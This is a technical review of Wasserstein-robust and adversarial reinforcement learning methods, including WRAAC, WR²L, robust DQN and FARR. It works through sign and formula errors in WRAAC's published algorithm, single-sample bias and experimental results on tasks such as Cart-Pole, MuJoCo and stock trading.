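WRAAC builds on Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a standard algorithm that trains two networks. The critic, with weights w, estimates the cost u_w(s) from each state onward, and the actor chooses the actions. For each step in the nominal simulator, WRAAC should do the following:

1. Take an action a from the actor in state s, and record the cost c and the next state y.
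2. Shift y to the state z that maximises u_w(z) − λκ(z, y).
3. Adjust λ until the average transport cost equals δ.
4. Compute the error e = c + γ[ λδ + u_w(z) − λκ(z, y) ] − u_w(s).
5. Update the critic to reduce e², and update the actor so that a becomes less likely if e is positive and more likely if e is negative.

For example, let u_w(z) = z, γ = 0.9, s = y = 2 and c = 0.3. The ordinary A2C error is 0.3 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = 0.1. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 10, the shifted state is 2.1, the two terms with λ cancel, and the error is 0.3 + 0.9 × 2.1 − 2 = 0.19. WRAAC discourages this action more strongly than A2C because the action leads to a state close to states with higher u_w.

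The algorithm doesn't need a second agent or control over the simulator's friction or masses. The extra computation is the gradient of the critic with respect to its input, which shows the direction in which the state gets worse.

That search is reliable only if the inner problem has a single peak. For p = 2, this holds when λ is larger than the curvature of u_w. Hou and colleagues instead suggest that a λ above the slope of u_w is enough, but a function can have a small slope and still curve sharply. For example, the slope of sin(10z)/10 never exceeds 1, but its curvature reaches 10, so with λ = 2 the search can stop at a peak that is not the highest.

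### Errors in the published algorithm

Hou and colleagues offer two ways to find the shifted state. One follows the gradient uphill from y, which is correct. The other is an explicit formula, which for p = 2 they print as

z = y − ∇u_w(y)/λ

Setting the derivative of the inner problem to zero gives a plus sign:

z = y + ∇u_w(z)/λ

In the worked case, the printed formula shifts the state to y − ε, the best position within reach, so the estimated cost is y − ε instead of y + ε. An agent trained with it would prepare for the best case rather than the worst. This is the most serious error for anyone who reimplements the method.

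The correct formula also evaluates the gradient at z instead of y, which matters where u_w is curved. For u(z) = z², y = 1 and λ = 4, the best shifted state is 2, but using the gradient at y gives 1.5.

The λ update has the wrong sign too. The dual problem minimises over λ, and the derivative of its objective is δ minus the average transport cost. The algorithm should therefore subtract a multiple of this derivative, but the published listing adds it. In the worked case with λ = 5, the derivative is 0.005 − 0.02 = −0.015. Subtracting it raises λ towards the correct value of 10, whereas adding it lowers λ, so the shifts keep growing. Starting from λ = 20, the published update keeps raising λ, and the shifts shrink towards zero. A reimplementation has to reverse the sign and keep λ from falling below 0.

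β₁, β₂, β₃ and β₄ are the step sizes for the shift, λ, the critic and the actor. Hou and colleagues require each to become negligible compared with the next, which makes the shift the slowest part and the actor the fastest. The convergence theory they cite requires the reverse order, in which the inner problems settle first, so that the critic learns from nearly correct shifts and the actor from a nearly correct critic. Their claim that the algorithm converges to a local minimum therefore does not follow. That order would also be a better guide in practice, though a neural critic may still violate the theory's other conditions.

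The listing also takes only one gradient step for each shift. With p = 2, the penalty has zero gradient at the starting point z = y, so the step leads to y + β₁∇u_w(y), and neither λ nor δ affects the step's length. A reimplementation should take enough steps for the penalty to matter, or solve the corrected formula.

The suggested starting value for λ can also cause problems. Hou and colleagues recommend a value above 1/ε, citing Blanchet and Murthy's formula for the worst-case probability of an event, but print ε where the original has δ. That formula applies when u is either 0 or 1. For a cost with slope L, the right λ is L/ε, so multiplying all costs by 10 also multiplies the right λ by 10. A poor starting value does harm mainly when λ gets few correct updates.

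Two further slips do not affect the algorithm. The first concerns the derivative of u* with respect to δ, which the algorithm never uses. The second is in a published equation that uses a single λ for all the actions of a random policy, which would let the adversary use more of its allowance on the most sensitive action. If two equally likely actions lead to states where u has slopes of 1 and 3, separate limits raise the expected cost by 2ε, while a shared λ raises it by about 2.24ε. The algorithm's description gives each action its own λ, and a deterministic policy takes only one action in each state.

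### Estimating λ from one next state

Hou and colleagues let the algorithm draw several actions and several next states at each state, but suggest using one of each for faster convergence. With random dynamics, this biases the estimated worst case. The dual first averages over next states and then minimises over λ. With one sample, the algorithm minimises for each next state separately, and the average of those minimums can only be lower:

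E_y[ min over λ of g(λ, y) ] ≤ min over λ of E_y[ g(λ, y) ]

where g(λ, y) is the expression inside the dual for one next state.

Suppose the nominal model leads with equal probability to a region where u is flat and to one where it has a slope of 2. With p = 2 and ε = 0.1, the true adversary shifts only the half of the probability in the sloping region. It can move that half by 0.141, which raises the expected cost by the same amount. If the algorithm fits λ to each next state separately, no state can move further than 0.1, and the expected cost rises by only 0.1. The agent therefore underestimates the increase in cost by almost a third, and longer training doesn't correct this.

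Drawing several next states from the same state and action reduces the bias, but this requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Alternatively, λ can be carried over from step to step and changed slowly, so that it averages over many next states. If different states share that λ, however, the adversary can perturb some states more by perturbing others less, and the limit then applies only to the average, as in WR²L.

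If the simulator is deterministic, each action leads to only one next state and the bias disappears, but a second bias remains. Ordinary A2C treats the critic's target as a constant, but WRAAC also differentiates the part that depends on u_w(z). With a single sample, the critic then minimises the average of e², which is the square of the average error plus the variance of the error. This favours estimates that reduce the variance, even if they are wrong on average. The error varies even in a deterministic simulator because the actor chooses its actions at random during training.

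### The Cart-Pole test

The only experiment uses Cart-Pole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Hou and colleagues trained one policy with WRAAC and one with A2C under the default settings, then changed the force of each push or the mass of the pole. They tested each policy 100 times and counted how many steps it kept the pole up.

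When they changed the force slightly from its default of 10, the two policies did equally well. At much larger values, such as 100, the WRAAC policy kept the pole up for longer. When they raised the pole's mass from its default of 0.1, the performance of both policies collapsed above about 1.25. The results appear only as curves with standard deviations.

The 100 test runs measure how much a trained policy's score varies, but not how much the outcome would change if training were repeated with a different random seed. A2C was also the only baseline. There was no comparison with random shifts of the same size, so the result at high force could come from disturbing the critic's targets in any direction, not just the worst one.

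The radius is also so large that the exact robust problem would leave the agent nothing to learn. The test uses p = 2 and δ = 3, so ε = √6, or about 2.45. A run ends when the cart is more than 2.4 from the centre of the track or the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees (about 0.21 radians). An adversary with this radius could therefore end any run in a single step, whatever the agent did.

A smaller radius would not have covered the changes in force in the test. With the pole upright and the simulator's standard masses, one push of force 10 changes the cart's speed by about 0.20 and the pole's angular speed by about 0.29. At force 100, both changes are ten times as large, and the predicted next state moves by about 3.2. The distance adds up positions, angles and speeds without weighting them, so a ball large enough to cover this push also lets the adversary move the cart off the track.

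Since the agent did learn, the algorithm cannot have solved that problem exactly, and its settings suggest why. For every step that did not end the run, Hou and colleagues set λ to 5 and started the search for z from a shift they had designed by hand:

z = y + δ × (0, 1/√26, 0, 5/√26)

The vector in brackets has length 1, so the starting shift has length 3, which is already outside the radius of 2.45. The shift adds 0.59 to the cart's speed and 2.94 to the pole's angular speed in every state. This makes things worse when the pole leans in the direction of the added motion, but it can help when the pole leans the other way. A push instead moves the cart and the top of the pole in opposite directions.

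If the code follows the published listing, it computes the error before it changes λ, so resetting λ to 5 at every step would discard the change. The adversary would then be limited by a fixed penalty weight instead of a fixed radius, as in Morimoto and Doya's method, and δ = 3 would not measure how robust the policy is.

At the starting shift, the transport cost is 3²/2 = 4.5, so the two terms with λ add up to 5 × (3 − 4.5) = −7.5. This reduces the cost of each step where the pole stays up by 7.5 before discounting, in addition to the change from u_w(y) to u_w(z). The final step gets no such reduction because λ is 0 there. Cart-Pole's reward is 1 per step, so the reduction could act as a large bonus for keeping the pole up. The size of the bonus depends on how far the search moved z, and the published description gives no step sizes.

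Hou and colleagues attribute the shared collapse at a pole mass of 1.25 to a sudden change in the dynamics, and suggest that pole mass is a poor choice for such tests. A possible explanation is that the simulator computes the total mass only once, when it starts. If a tester then changes only the pole's mass, the total stays at 1.1, and the formula for the pole's angular acceleration divides by a quantity that falls to zero as the pole's mass nears 1.47. At 1.25, one push would accelerate the upright pole at about 92 radians per second squared, compared with 15 at the default mass. With the total mass updated, it would be about 11. We don't know whether the experiment updated the total mass, but a reimplementation should do so.

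### WRAAC compared with WR²L

Instead of shifting states, WR²L searches for a harmful set of simulator parameters, using runs in altered simulators to estimate how the return changes with them.

| | WRAAC | WR²L |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | W_p at most ε at every state and action | Average squared W_2 at most ε, over states and actions from random behaviour |
| Adversary's freedom | A new next-state distribution for every state and action | One set of parameters for the whole run |
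| Simulator access | Ordinary runs in the nominal simulator | Runs with altered masses, friction and other parameters |
| Guarantees | Exact duality, convergence of exact updates and an optimal policy, but none for the published network algorithm | Formulas for estimating derivatives from simulator runs, but no guarantee of finding the worst parameters |
| Evidence | Cart-Pole, against A2C | Cart-pole, hopper, walker and half-cheetah, against standard methods, RARL and PR-MDP |

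WRAAC has stronger theory than WR²L but weaker experiments. Abdullah and colleagues compared WR²L with other robust methods and varied up to 21 simulator parameters at once, while the WRAAC test changed one parameter at a time on a single small task. Neither paper compares the two methods.

The choice between WRAAC and WR²L depends on what the designer can change and what kind of error seems likely. WRAAC can train on a simulator whose inner workings are fixed, but its adversary may produce transitions that no physical system could make. Abdullah and colleagues ran into this problem with WR²L when they first used neural networks to represent the altered dynamics. The networks produced poles that changed angle with no angular speed, so the researchers varied simulator parameters instead, which keeps every transition physically valid. However, this limits WR²L's adversary to errors that some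 setting of those parameters would produce. If the simulator has no parameter for a loose joint or a delayed motor command, the agent may never train against anything like it.

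## Estimating the Wasserstein worst case from samples

WRAAC needs a worst next state for every transition it trains on, but the simulator usually supplies only one next state per transition. A neural critic estimates the values of other possible next states, and because the critic is still learning, the worst one keeps changing. Finding it accurately would require searching over states inside a search over λ, for every transition in every update. Later methods avoid part of this work, usually by solving a slightly different problem.

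### Learning the shifts with a network

Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, train small networks to shift the observed next states. Their agent receives a cost as well as a reward, for example whenever a joint moves too fast, and must keep its expected total cost within a budget B. The robust problem is

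max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ], subject to max over P in U of C(π, P) ≤ B

where C is the expected discounted cost. The two inner problems are separate, so the agent must plan for one floor that slows it down most and another that strains its joints most.

The uncertainty set limits the transport cost from the nominal next-state distribution, as in WRAAC, but measures relative changes. If the nominal model moves coordinate i from sᵢ to yᵢ and the adversary moves it to zᵢ instead, the distance is

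d(y, z) = average over i of [ (zᵢ − sᵢ) / (yᵢ − sᵢ) − 1 ]²

For a sliding block, lowering the friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.6 reduces the speed lost per step by 40%, whatever the units or the time step. The limit therefore avoids the scaling problem of ordinary distances. However, the adversary cannot disturb a coordinate that the nominal model leaves unchanged, so it cannot push a robot that is standing still.

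The main theorem of Queeney and colleagues replaces the search over distributions with a search over functions g that map each nominal next state y to another state g(y). The worst expected value is the average value at g(y) under the g that makes this average lowest while keeping the average distance between y and g(y) within the limit. The theorem requires the value function to be semicontinuous with a finite average, and a worst-case distribution to exist, as one does if the set of states is compact.

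It can also fail when the dynamics are deterministic, a case the theorem does not exclude. There is then only one y, and g can send it to only one place, so g cannot split the probability. In the earlier example of a robot that fails if it lands 1 beyond y, the estimated risk would be 0 instead of 0.01. This matters because all the simulators in the tests are deterministic.

Training repeats these steps:

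1. Run the current policy in the nominal simulator and store the transitions.
2. Draw a batch of stored transitions. Update one network towards shifts that lower the expected reward and a second towards shifts that raise the expected cost.
3. Train the reward critic and the cost critic on the shifted next states.
4. Update the policy to reduce cost if it exceeds the budget, and otherwise to increase reward.

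Each network outputs a relative change δᵢ for every coordinate, which gives the shifted state

zᵢ = sᵢ + (yᵢ − sᵢ)(1 + δᵢ)

The root-mean-square of these changes over the stored transitions may be at most 2%. One multiplier per network enforces this limit, so there is no need to find λ for each transition. The limit applies only to an average, as in WR²L, but each δᵢ is also capped at 4%.

The shifts affect only the critics' training targets. No adversary acts while the robot collects data, so the method could in principle train on a real machine.

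### Results on tasks with safety limits

Queeney and colleagues tested five simulated tasks with a cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. For each method, they trained five policies per task for a million steps, then changed the length of the pole by up to 25%, the length of the walker's torso by up to 67%, or the density of the four-legged robot's torso by up to 50%. In the table, "safe" is the share of test cases in which a policy kept within its budget. Reward and cost are relative to safe reinforcement learning without robustness.

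| Training | Safe | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Learned shifts | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| PR-MDP, 10% of actions replaced | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| PR-MDP, 5% of actions replaced | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Random simulators, tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Random simulators, other parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Risk-averse model uncertainty | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |

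Learned shifts and the stronger PR-MDP adversary were about equally safe, but the learned shifts gave a higher reward. The PR-MDP adversary also interfered during data collection, and on the quadruped tasks it caused the highest training costs of any method. The learned shifts had the lowest training costs overall.

The two rows for random simulators show how much that approach depends on the designer guessing which parameter will change. Reward was the highest in the table when the designer randomised the parameter that later changed, but the policies were hardly safer than those with no robustness when the designer randomised friction or pole mass instead.

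The 87% is an experimental result that the theorem does not explain. For the sliding block, a cap of 4% covers only friction coefficients between 0.96 and 1.04. The changes in the tests were much larger, so most of them probably lay outside the uncertainty set. The percentages also come from only 25 trained policies per method. Comparing the learned shifts with random shifts of the same size would show whether the direction of the learned shifts matters. The closest comparison in the table is the last row's method, which assumes a distribution over possible dynamics and gives the bad ones more weight. It was less safe than learned shifts.

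### Replacing the worst state with a weighted average

A search that follows the critic's gradient can miss a distant state that is much worse than its surroundings. In *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025) instead sample many candidate next states and give the worst ones the most weight. Their method, robust DQN, modifies the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a standard algorithm in which a network estimates the return Q(s, a) of each action. Robust DQN handles continuous states and a finite set of actions.

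The uncertainty set uses the Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed version of W_1:

W_τ(P₀, P) = min over ξ of { E[ ‖y − z‖ ] + τ · KL( ξ ‖ P₀ × ν ) }

As before, ξ is a plan that moves probability from y to z. The designer chooses ν, a distribution over possible next states. The second term penalises plans that differ from drawing z independently from ν, which favours spreading the probability out. As the weight τ goes to 0, the distance approaches W_1. (Lu and colleagues write δ for τ.)

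Let F(z) = r(s, a, z) + γ max over b of Q(z, b) be the value of landing in z. The worst-case value of an action is then

max over λ > 0 of { −λε + E_y[ softmin over z of ( F(z) + λ‖y − z‖ ) ] }

where the soft minimum of a function G is

softmin G = −λτ · log E[ exp( −G(z) / (λτ) ) ], with z drawn from ν

WRAAC's dual has an exact optimum over z in the same place. For two equally likely candidates with G = 1 and G = 2, the soft minimum is 1.07 when λτ = 0.1 and 1.38 when λτ = 1. It approaches the true minimum of 1 as λτ shrinks and the ordinary average of 1.5 as λτ grows. The soft minimum can be estimated using only samples from ν, so it can reflect a harmful jump across a flat region of the critic if a candidate lands on the far side.

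The choice of ν therefore matters. In one demonstration, Lu and colleagues used a nominal distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 whose samples exceed 0.8 about 10% of the time, and a ν whose samples do so only about once in 3,000 draws. The worst case should have pushed the state towards 1, but the estimate did not reach that worst case even with a very small τ.

Smoothing also sets a minimum radius ε. Suppose the nominal model always leads to 0.5 and ν is uniform between 0 and 1. No distribution satisfies the limit unless ε is at least 0.16 for τ = 0.1, or 0.039 for τ = 0.01. The nominal model is outside the set at every radius, because ν assigns zero probability to the single point 0.5. The convergence theory requires the nominal distribution to be in the set, so it does not cover a deterministic simulator with a continuous ν.

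### The robust DQN update and its guarantee

For each stored transition, robust DQN draws some candidates near the observed next state and others from across ν, and weights them to correct for the uneven sampling. It computes F at each candidate, so the designer must be able to evaluate the reward for next states that never occurred. It then finds λ by Newton's method, starting from the value last stored with that transition, and trains the network towards the resulting target.

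The sampled problem sometimes has no finite answer when it uses one observed next state and a finite number of candidates. The algorithm checks for this and skips the transitions that fail, and Lu and colleagues start training only if more than 99.5% of a large sample pass. Skipping can still bias the result if the transitions that fail are the ones with bad outcomes.

Because the method fits λ separately to each transition, it has the same single-sample bias as WRAAC and overestimates the worst-case value. Lu and colleagues derive this bias and accept it because several next states from the same state and action are often unavailable. In their stock-market test, they estimate that the bias is small compared with how much robustness lowers the value.

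If calculated exactly, the updates converge as they do for WRAAC. If every update has an error of at most η, the final error is at most about η / (1 − γ), and a policy that picks the best action under an estimate with error e loses at most 2e / (1 − γ) of its worst-case return. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01. The estimate can then be off by 1, and the bound on the policy's loss is 200, which is more than the maximum possible return of 100. The bounds also require a limit on the error at every state and action, and Lu and colleagues say they have not shown that the neural network meets this requirement.

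A variant for continuous actions uses the action output by a second network, the actor, instead of maximizing over b. The critic then estimates the worst-case value of the current policy rather than the best achievable worst-case value.

### A betting game and the stock market

In Lu and colleagues' first test, the agent sees a number between 0 and 1 and may bet that the next will be higher or lower. It wins the difference between the two numbers if it is right and loses M times that difference if it is wrong. The agent trains in a simulator fitted to five sample numbers, then plays the real game. This table gives the average reward per step over 100 repetitions, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.0001.

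| M | Method | Mean | 5th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DQN | 0.101 | 0.076 | 0.105 |
| 1 | Robust DQN | 0.091 | 0.067 | 0.096 |
| 5 | DQN | 0.032 | −0.110 | 0.062 |
| 5 | Robust DQN | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.049 |
| 10 | DQN | −0.009 | −0.257 | 0.043 |
| 10 | Robust DQN | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.032 |

Robustness helped only when wrong bets lost more than correct bets won, and the benefit also depended on the radius ε. For M = 5, the mean was 0.031 with ε = 0.05 and 0.027 with ε = 0.2, both slightly below ordinary DQN. The results favouring ε = 0.1 come from the real game, which a designer would not have in advance.

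In the second test, agents trained on a simulator of the S&P 500 share index, then traded on actual prices from 2021 to 2025. They could hold the index, bet against it or hold cash. The Sharpe ratio is the return above the interest rate, divided by the volatility.

| | Yearly log return | Volatility | Largest fall | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 12.3% | 17.0% | 25.4% | 0.585 |
| DQN | 7.9% | 14.6% | 17.7% | 0.367 |
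| Robust DQN, five settings | 6.2–7.9% | 8.7–11.2% | 10.8–15.0% | 0.362–0.516 |

All five robust settings had smaller falls than DQN, and four had a better Sharpe ratio, but none matched the index. Keeping half the money in the index and half in cash, at the test's 2.4% interest rate, would have returned between 7% and 8% a year with a volatility of about 8.5%, which is about as good as the best robust agents and requires no training. This is partly because the simulator underestimated the index's growth, at 10.1% a year compared with 12.3% in reality, so extra caution was the wrong correction. The test covers only one stretch of market history, with five random starts per setting, and is stronger evidence that robust DQN improves on DQN than that either is a good way to trade.

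### How the worst case changes with the policy

A policy-gradient method needs to know how the worst-case return responds to a small change in the policy's parameters θ. The adversary's best reply also changes with θ, and it has no simple formula to differentiate. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, work this out for tasks with a fixed number of steps T. Their objective is

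max over θ of J(θ), where J(θ) = min over P of E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} + g(s_T) ]

Here g is a final reward, and the adversary has the same kind of uncertainty set as in WRAAC.

The set of distributions available to the adversary does not depend on θ. If exactly one of them is worst, the adversary's adjustment to a tiny change in θ has no first-order effect on the return, so the gradient can treat the current worst-case dynamics as fixed:

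∇J(θ) = E*[ Σₜ Gₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

E* is the average over runs in the worst-case dynamics, and Gₜ(s, a) is the worst-case return from taking action a in state s at step t. This is the ordinary policy gradient, computed under the worst-case dynamics instead of the nominal ones.

The nominal simulator cannot produce those runs directly. Hafsi and colleagues therefore calculate the gradient backwards from the last step. With z*(y) for the worst shift of a nominal next state y, the update is

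∇Vₜ(s) = E_a[ Gₜ(s, a) ∇ log πₜ(a | s) + E_y[ ∇Vₜ₊₁( z*(y) ) ] ]

starting from ∇V_T = 0. The actor-critic version learns this gradient alongside the value. The gradient has one entry per policy parameter, which makes it expensive to represent for a large network. In their finite-state experiments, Hafsi and colleagues report that keeping the whole recursion was important for the accuracy of the policy.

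### Ties between worst cases

The gradient formula fails when several distributions tie for the worst case. Suppose the nominal model always leads to position 0 on a line, the values at positions 0, 1 and 2 are 10, 5 and 0, and the adversary can choose any distribution within a W_1 distance of 0.5 from the nominal one. It can move half the probability to position 1 or a quarter of it to position 2. Either choice lowers the expected value to 7.5.

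If a policy change raises the value at position 1, the adversary uses position 2 and the worst case does not improve. If a change lowers the value at position 1 by a small amount h, the worst case falls by h/2. The slope is therefore 0 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. Hafsi and colleagues prove that, in general, the derivative is the lowest of the slopes under the tied distributions when θ increases and the highest when θ decreases.

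Ties can occur at the policy with the highest worst-case return. Suppose the adversary can send the agent to either of two states, and the policy pushes left with the same probability θ in both. The agent earns 1 for pushing left in the first state or right in the second, and 0 otherwise. The worst-case return is min(θ, 1 − θ), which is highest at the tie, θ = 0.5. Gradient ascent with steps of 0.1 from θ = 0.45 alternates between 0.55 and 0.45 and never converges.

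Hafsi and colleagues handle this for problems with finitely many states and actions. For each step, state and action, the worst distribution solves a linear program whose variables are the amounts of probability moved between each pair of states. The set of allowed distributions has finitely many corners, so J is the minimum of finitely many smooth functions, one for every choice of corners. In each round, their method takes the functions that are lowest or nearly lowest at the current policy and looks for a policy change that raises them all. They prove that J never falls between rounds and that the policies approach points where no small change gives a first-order improvement, though such a point may be only a local optimum.

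This guarantee holds only when the nominal probabilities and the solutions are exact, so it does not cover estimation from samples. The programs also grow quickly with the number of states. With 100 states, each program has 10,000 variables, and one pass through a ten-step task with four actions requires solving 4,000 programs.

For continuous states, the theory assumes compact state and action sets, continuous rewards and dynamics, smooth policies, and values that respond stably to θ. The gradient formula also requires a unique λ and a unique worst shift for every nominal next state. For orders above 1, the shift is unique if the reward plus the next value is a convex function of the next state, as in some linear-quadratic problems, but a neural critic is rarely convex. Hafsi and colleagues report that their algorithm closely recovers the exact policies on finite-state benchmarks, where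 those policies can be computed. They also test a neural version on a continuous control problem, but the convergence proof does not cover that version.

If the reward plus the next value always lies between −C and C, the best λ is at most 2C / ε^q, where q is the order of the distance and the transport cost is ‖z − y‖^q. This bound limits the search for λ, which is useful even without the convergence proof. For C = 10, ε = 0.1 and q = 2, the search can stop at 2,000. Unlike WRAAC's suggested starting value, the bound grows with C.

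## How strong the training adversary should be

Designers control the strength of an adversary mainly through the radius, which the max-min objective takes as given. The argument for training against the worst environment in a set rests on four premises:

1. The set contains the real environment.
2. The worst environment in the set is worth preparing for.
3. Training can find that environment, or one nearly as bad.
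4. The loss in nominal performance is acceptable.

### Objections and replies

If the real environment lies outside the set, the worst-case return is no longer a lower bound on the real return. A designer can seldom be sure that it lies inside, because no simulator describes a real machine completely. However, training with disturbances often helps outside the set too. RARL's policies trained only against pushes but also coped better with changed masses. In a finger-spinning task, *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that training on a narrow range of simulators worked well in test conditions outside that range. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) reports that training a tool-using language model only on other disturbances cut its performance drop from runtime errors by about 27%. These results support robust training as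 a practical method, but they don't guarantee a minimum return outside the set.

A wider set is more likely to contain the real environment, but its worst member may also be less realistic. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that must decide whether to look for a bowl in three cabinets, one of them locked. A failed search lowers the reward, so the adversary always hides the bowl in the locked cabinet, and the robot learns never to look, even though in deployment the bowl is always in a cabinet that opens. Excluding the locked cabinet from the set would fix this without changing the worst-case objective, because the best policy would then be to search. But nobody can list every impossible layout of a warehouse by hand.

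Finding the worst environment is also hard. For a non-rectangular set, even the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard to compute, and alternating training may cycle or diverge. But the agent can still learn from a bad environment that isn't the worst. The learned adversaries of Marquis and colleagues were not guaranteed to be the worst, yet after 500 rounds they produced better pilots than random shifts did. Missing the worst environment matters more when a designer reports the result as a worst-case return, because it makes the policy look safer than it is.

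A policy trained against a strong adversary may give up too much nominal performance. In *Sim2Act*, a study of supply-chain decisions, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that worst-case training can make a policy abandon risky actions altogether, including those with high rewards. A designer can measure this loss in the nominal simulator before deployment. Whether it is acceptable depends on how often bad conditions occur and how serious a failure would be.

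### Training on many random simulators

The main alternative to an adversary is domain randomisation, which draws new simulator parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, at the start of every episode and trains the policy to maximise its average return. As *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) explains, the hope is that with enough variety the real world will look like one more variation. The idea predates deep learning. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), researchers in 1995 added random noise to sensors and actuators during training, and this was arguably the first successful transfer of a policy from a simulator to a robot.

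Some randomisation can be essential. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomisation stayed upright in simulation about as often as the randomised one, but on the real bicycle the unrandomised policy vibrated strongly and fell at once. However, *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* found that narrow randomisation ranges often improved on nominal training, while wider ones could reduce the gain. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomising only what remains uncertain.

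Memory also helps, as it did for Dai and colleagues' two-legged robot. Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) prove in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* that, under mild conditions, a policy trained on random simulators can transfer without real-world training data, and they stress the role of memory in their theory.

*EPOpt* (2016) trains for a goal between the average and the worst case. It runs the policy in many sampled simulators and updates it using only the runs with the lowest returns, for example the worst 10%. In the earlier example, plan A returns 10 in the nominal model and 2 in the bad one, while plan B returns 8 and 6. If a quarter of the sampled simulators are bad, A has the higher average over all runs, but over the worst half A averages 6 and B averages 7. Training therefore favors B whenever it uses less than the worst 75% of runs. Because EPOpt selects runs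 rather than simulators, it also gives more weight to runs that went badly by chance.

Abdullah and colleagues object that sampling may need a very large number of simulators when many parameters vary. Suppose a policy fails only if every parameter lies in the worst tenth of its range. With two parameters, one random simulator in 100 meets this condition. With 21, the largest number in the WR²L tests, one in 10²¹ does. WR²L instead follows estimated gradients. A gradient search can estimate the effect of each parameter from two altered simulators, or 42 in all. WR²L's quadratic approximation of the distance also needs second derivatives, and 21 parameters have 231 distinct ones. The number of simulators needed then grows with the square of the number of parameters instead of exponentially, although each estimate takes several runs because returns are noisy.

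This comparison assumes that the goal is to find the single worst simulator. EPOpt trains on only the worst fraction of its sampled runs, and it can pick out the worst 100 of 1,000 however many parameters vary. Those runs will probably miss a rare, disastrous combination of parameters, but a gradient search can miss it too if the return barely changes near its starting point.

Averaging is the better choice when the designer knows roughly how common each condition is and can tolerate occasional failures. Rare conditions have little weight in the average, so averaging is a poor choice if one of them could cause serious harm. SPiDR, one of the methods in the *RobustRLlib* (2026) benchmark, makes domain randomisation somewhat more cautious by giving the policy an extra safety penalty where the sampled simulators disagree about the next state.

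### Leaving out impossible environments

Lanier and colleagues' method, FARR, keeps the worst-case objective but gives the adversary a large penalty for choosing an infeasible environment. An environment is feasible if some policy can achieve a return of at least λ in it, where λ is set by the designer. In the cabinet example, λ is 1 and the penalty is 500, so the adversary moves the bowl to the accessible cabinet that is harder to reach, and the robot learns to search.

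FARR builds up a pool of agent policies and a pool of environments. In each round, it computes the best mixture for each side, trains a new agent policy against the current mixture of environments, and adds three environments chosen at random. For every new environment, it trains a separate policy to estimate the best achievable return.

One test, Lava World, is a small platform surrounded by lava, with a goal that the agent cannot see. The agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches the goal, for up to 20 steps, and loses 15 points if it enters the lava, even if the goal is there. With λ = −10, only goals on the platform are feasible. Ordinary max-min training taught the agent to jump straight into the lava, because the adversary always put the goal there. Domain randomisation taught it the same behaviour, because most of the possible goals were in the lava. FARR's agent searched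 the platform and had the best worst-case score over the feasible goals.

Lanier and colleagues also tried an adversary that maximises regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible one. Suppose the agent gets 2 in one environment, where 10 is possible, and 1 in another, where 3 is possible. The regret adversary chooses the first environment because its gap is larger. With λ = 3, FARR's adversary chooses the second because the agent's return is lower there. In Lava World, the regret agent trained mostly on platform goals, but its worst-case performance was still below FARR's.

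In three MuJoCo tasks (half-cheetah, hopper and walker), the adversary chose the distribution of random sideways forces on the robot's torso. FARR did well at all three values of λ tested for each robot. Domain randomisation and regret did well only in some cases, and ordinary max-min training failed throughout. The scores appear only as curves. To find out which force distributions were feasible, Lanier and colleagues trained seven policies for each of 121 settings, or 847 per robot.

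FARR's estimate of feasibility can be wrong in two ways. If the evaluating policy fails to learn a solvable environment, FARR excludes that environment, even though it may be the hard case the designer cares about. The evaluating policy also trains on a single environment, whereas the agent must handle all of them without knowing which one it faces. Environments that are solvable individually can still be impossible to handle together, as with the cart that had to make its first push without a reliable sensor. FARR also finds new environments by random search, which becomes inefficient when many parameters vary.

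### Starting with a less rational adversary

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, keep the adversary's maximum force fixed but vary how consistently it chooses the most harmful action. Their method, QARL, makes the probability of each action proportional to

exp( −J / α )

where J is the agent's return after that action and α is a temperature. At a high temperature, the adversary acts almost at random. As α approaches 0, it always chooses the worst action, as in RARL.

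In the published settings, the average temperature starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.001. If the adversary has two possible pushes, and one lowers the return by 0.05 more than the other, it chooses the more harmful push 73% of the time at the starting temperature and practically always at the final one. QARL lowers the temperature only while the agent's estimated return stays above a threshold, and it limits how far the temperature distribution can move in one update.

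Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with other methods on 15 simulated control tasks, with ten random starts each. The table gives the change relative to Soft Actor-Critic trained without an adversary. Performance seems to mean nominal performance, while robustness covers performance under changes such as different masses and friction.

| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
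| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Fixed schedule for force | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Adaptive schedule for force | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

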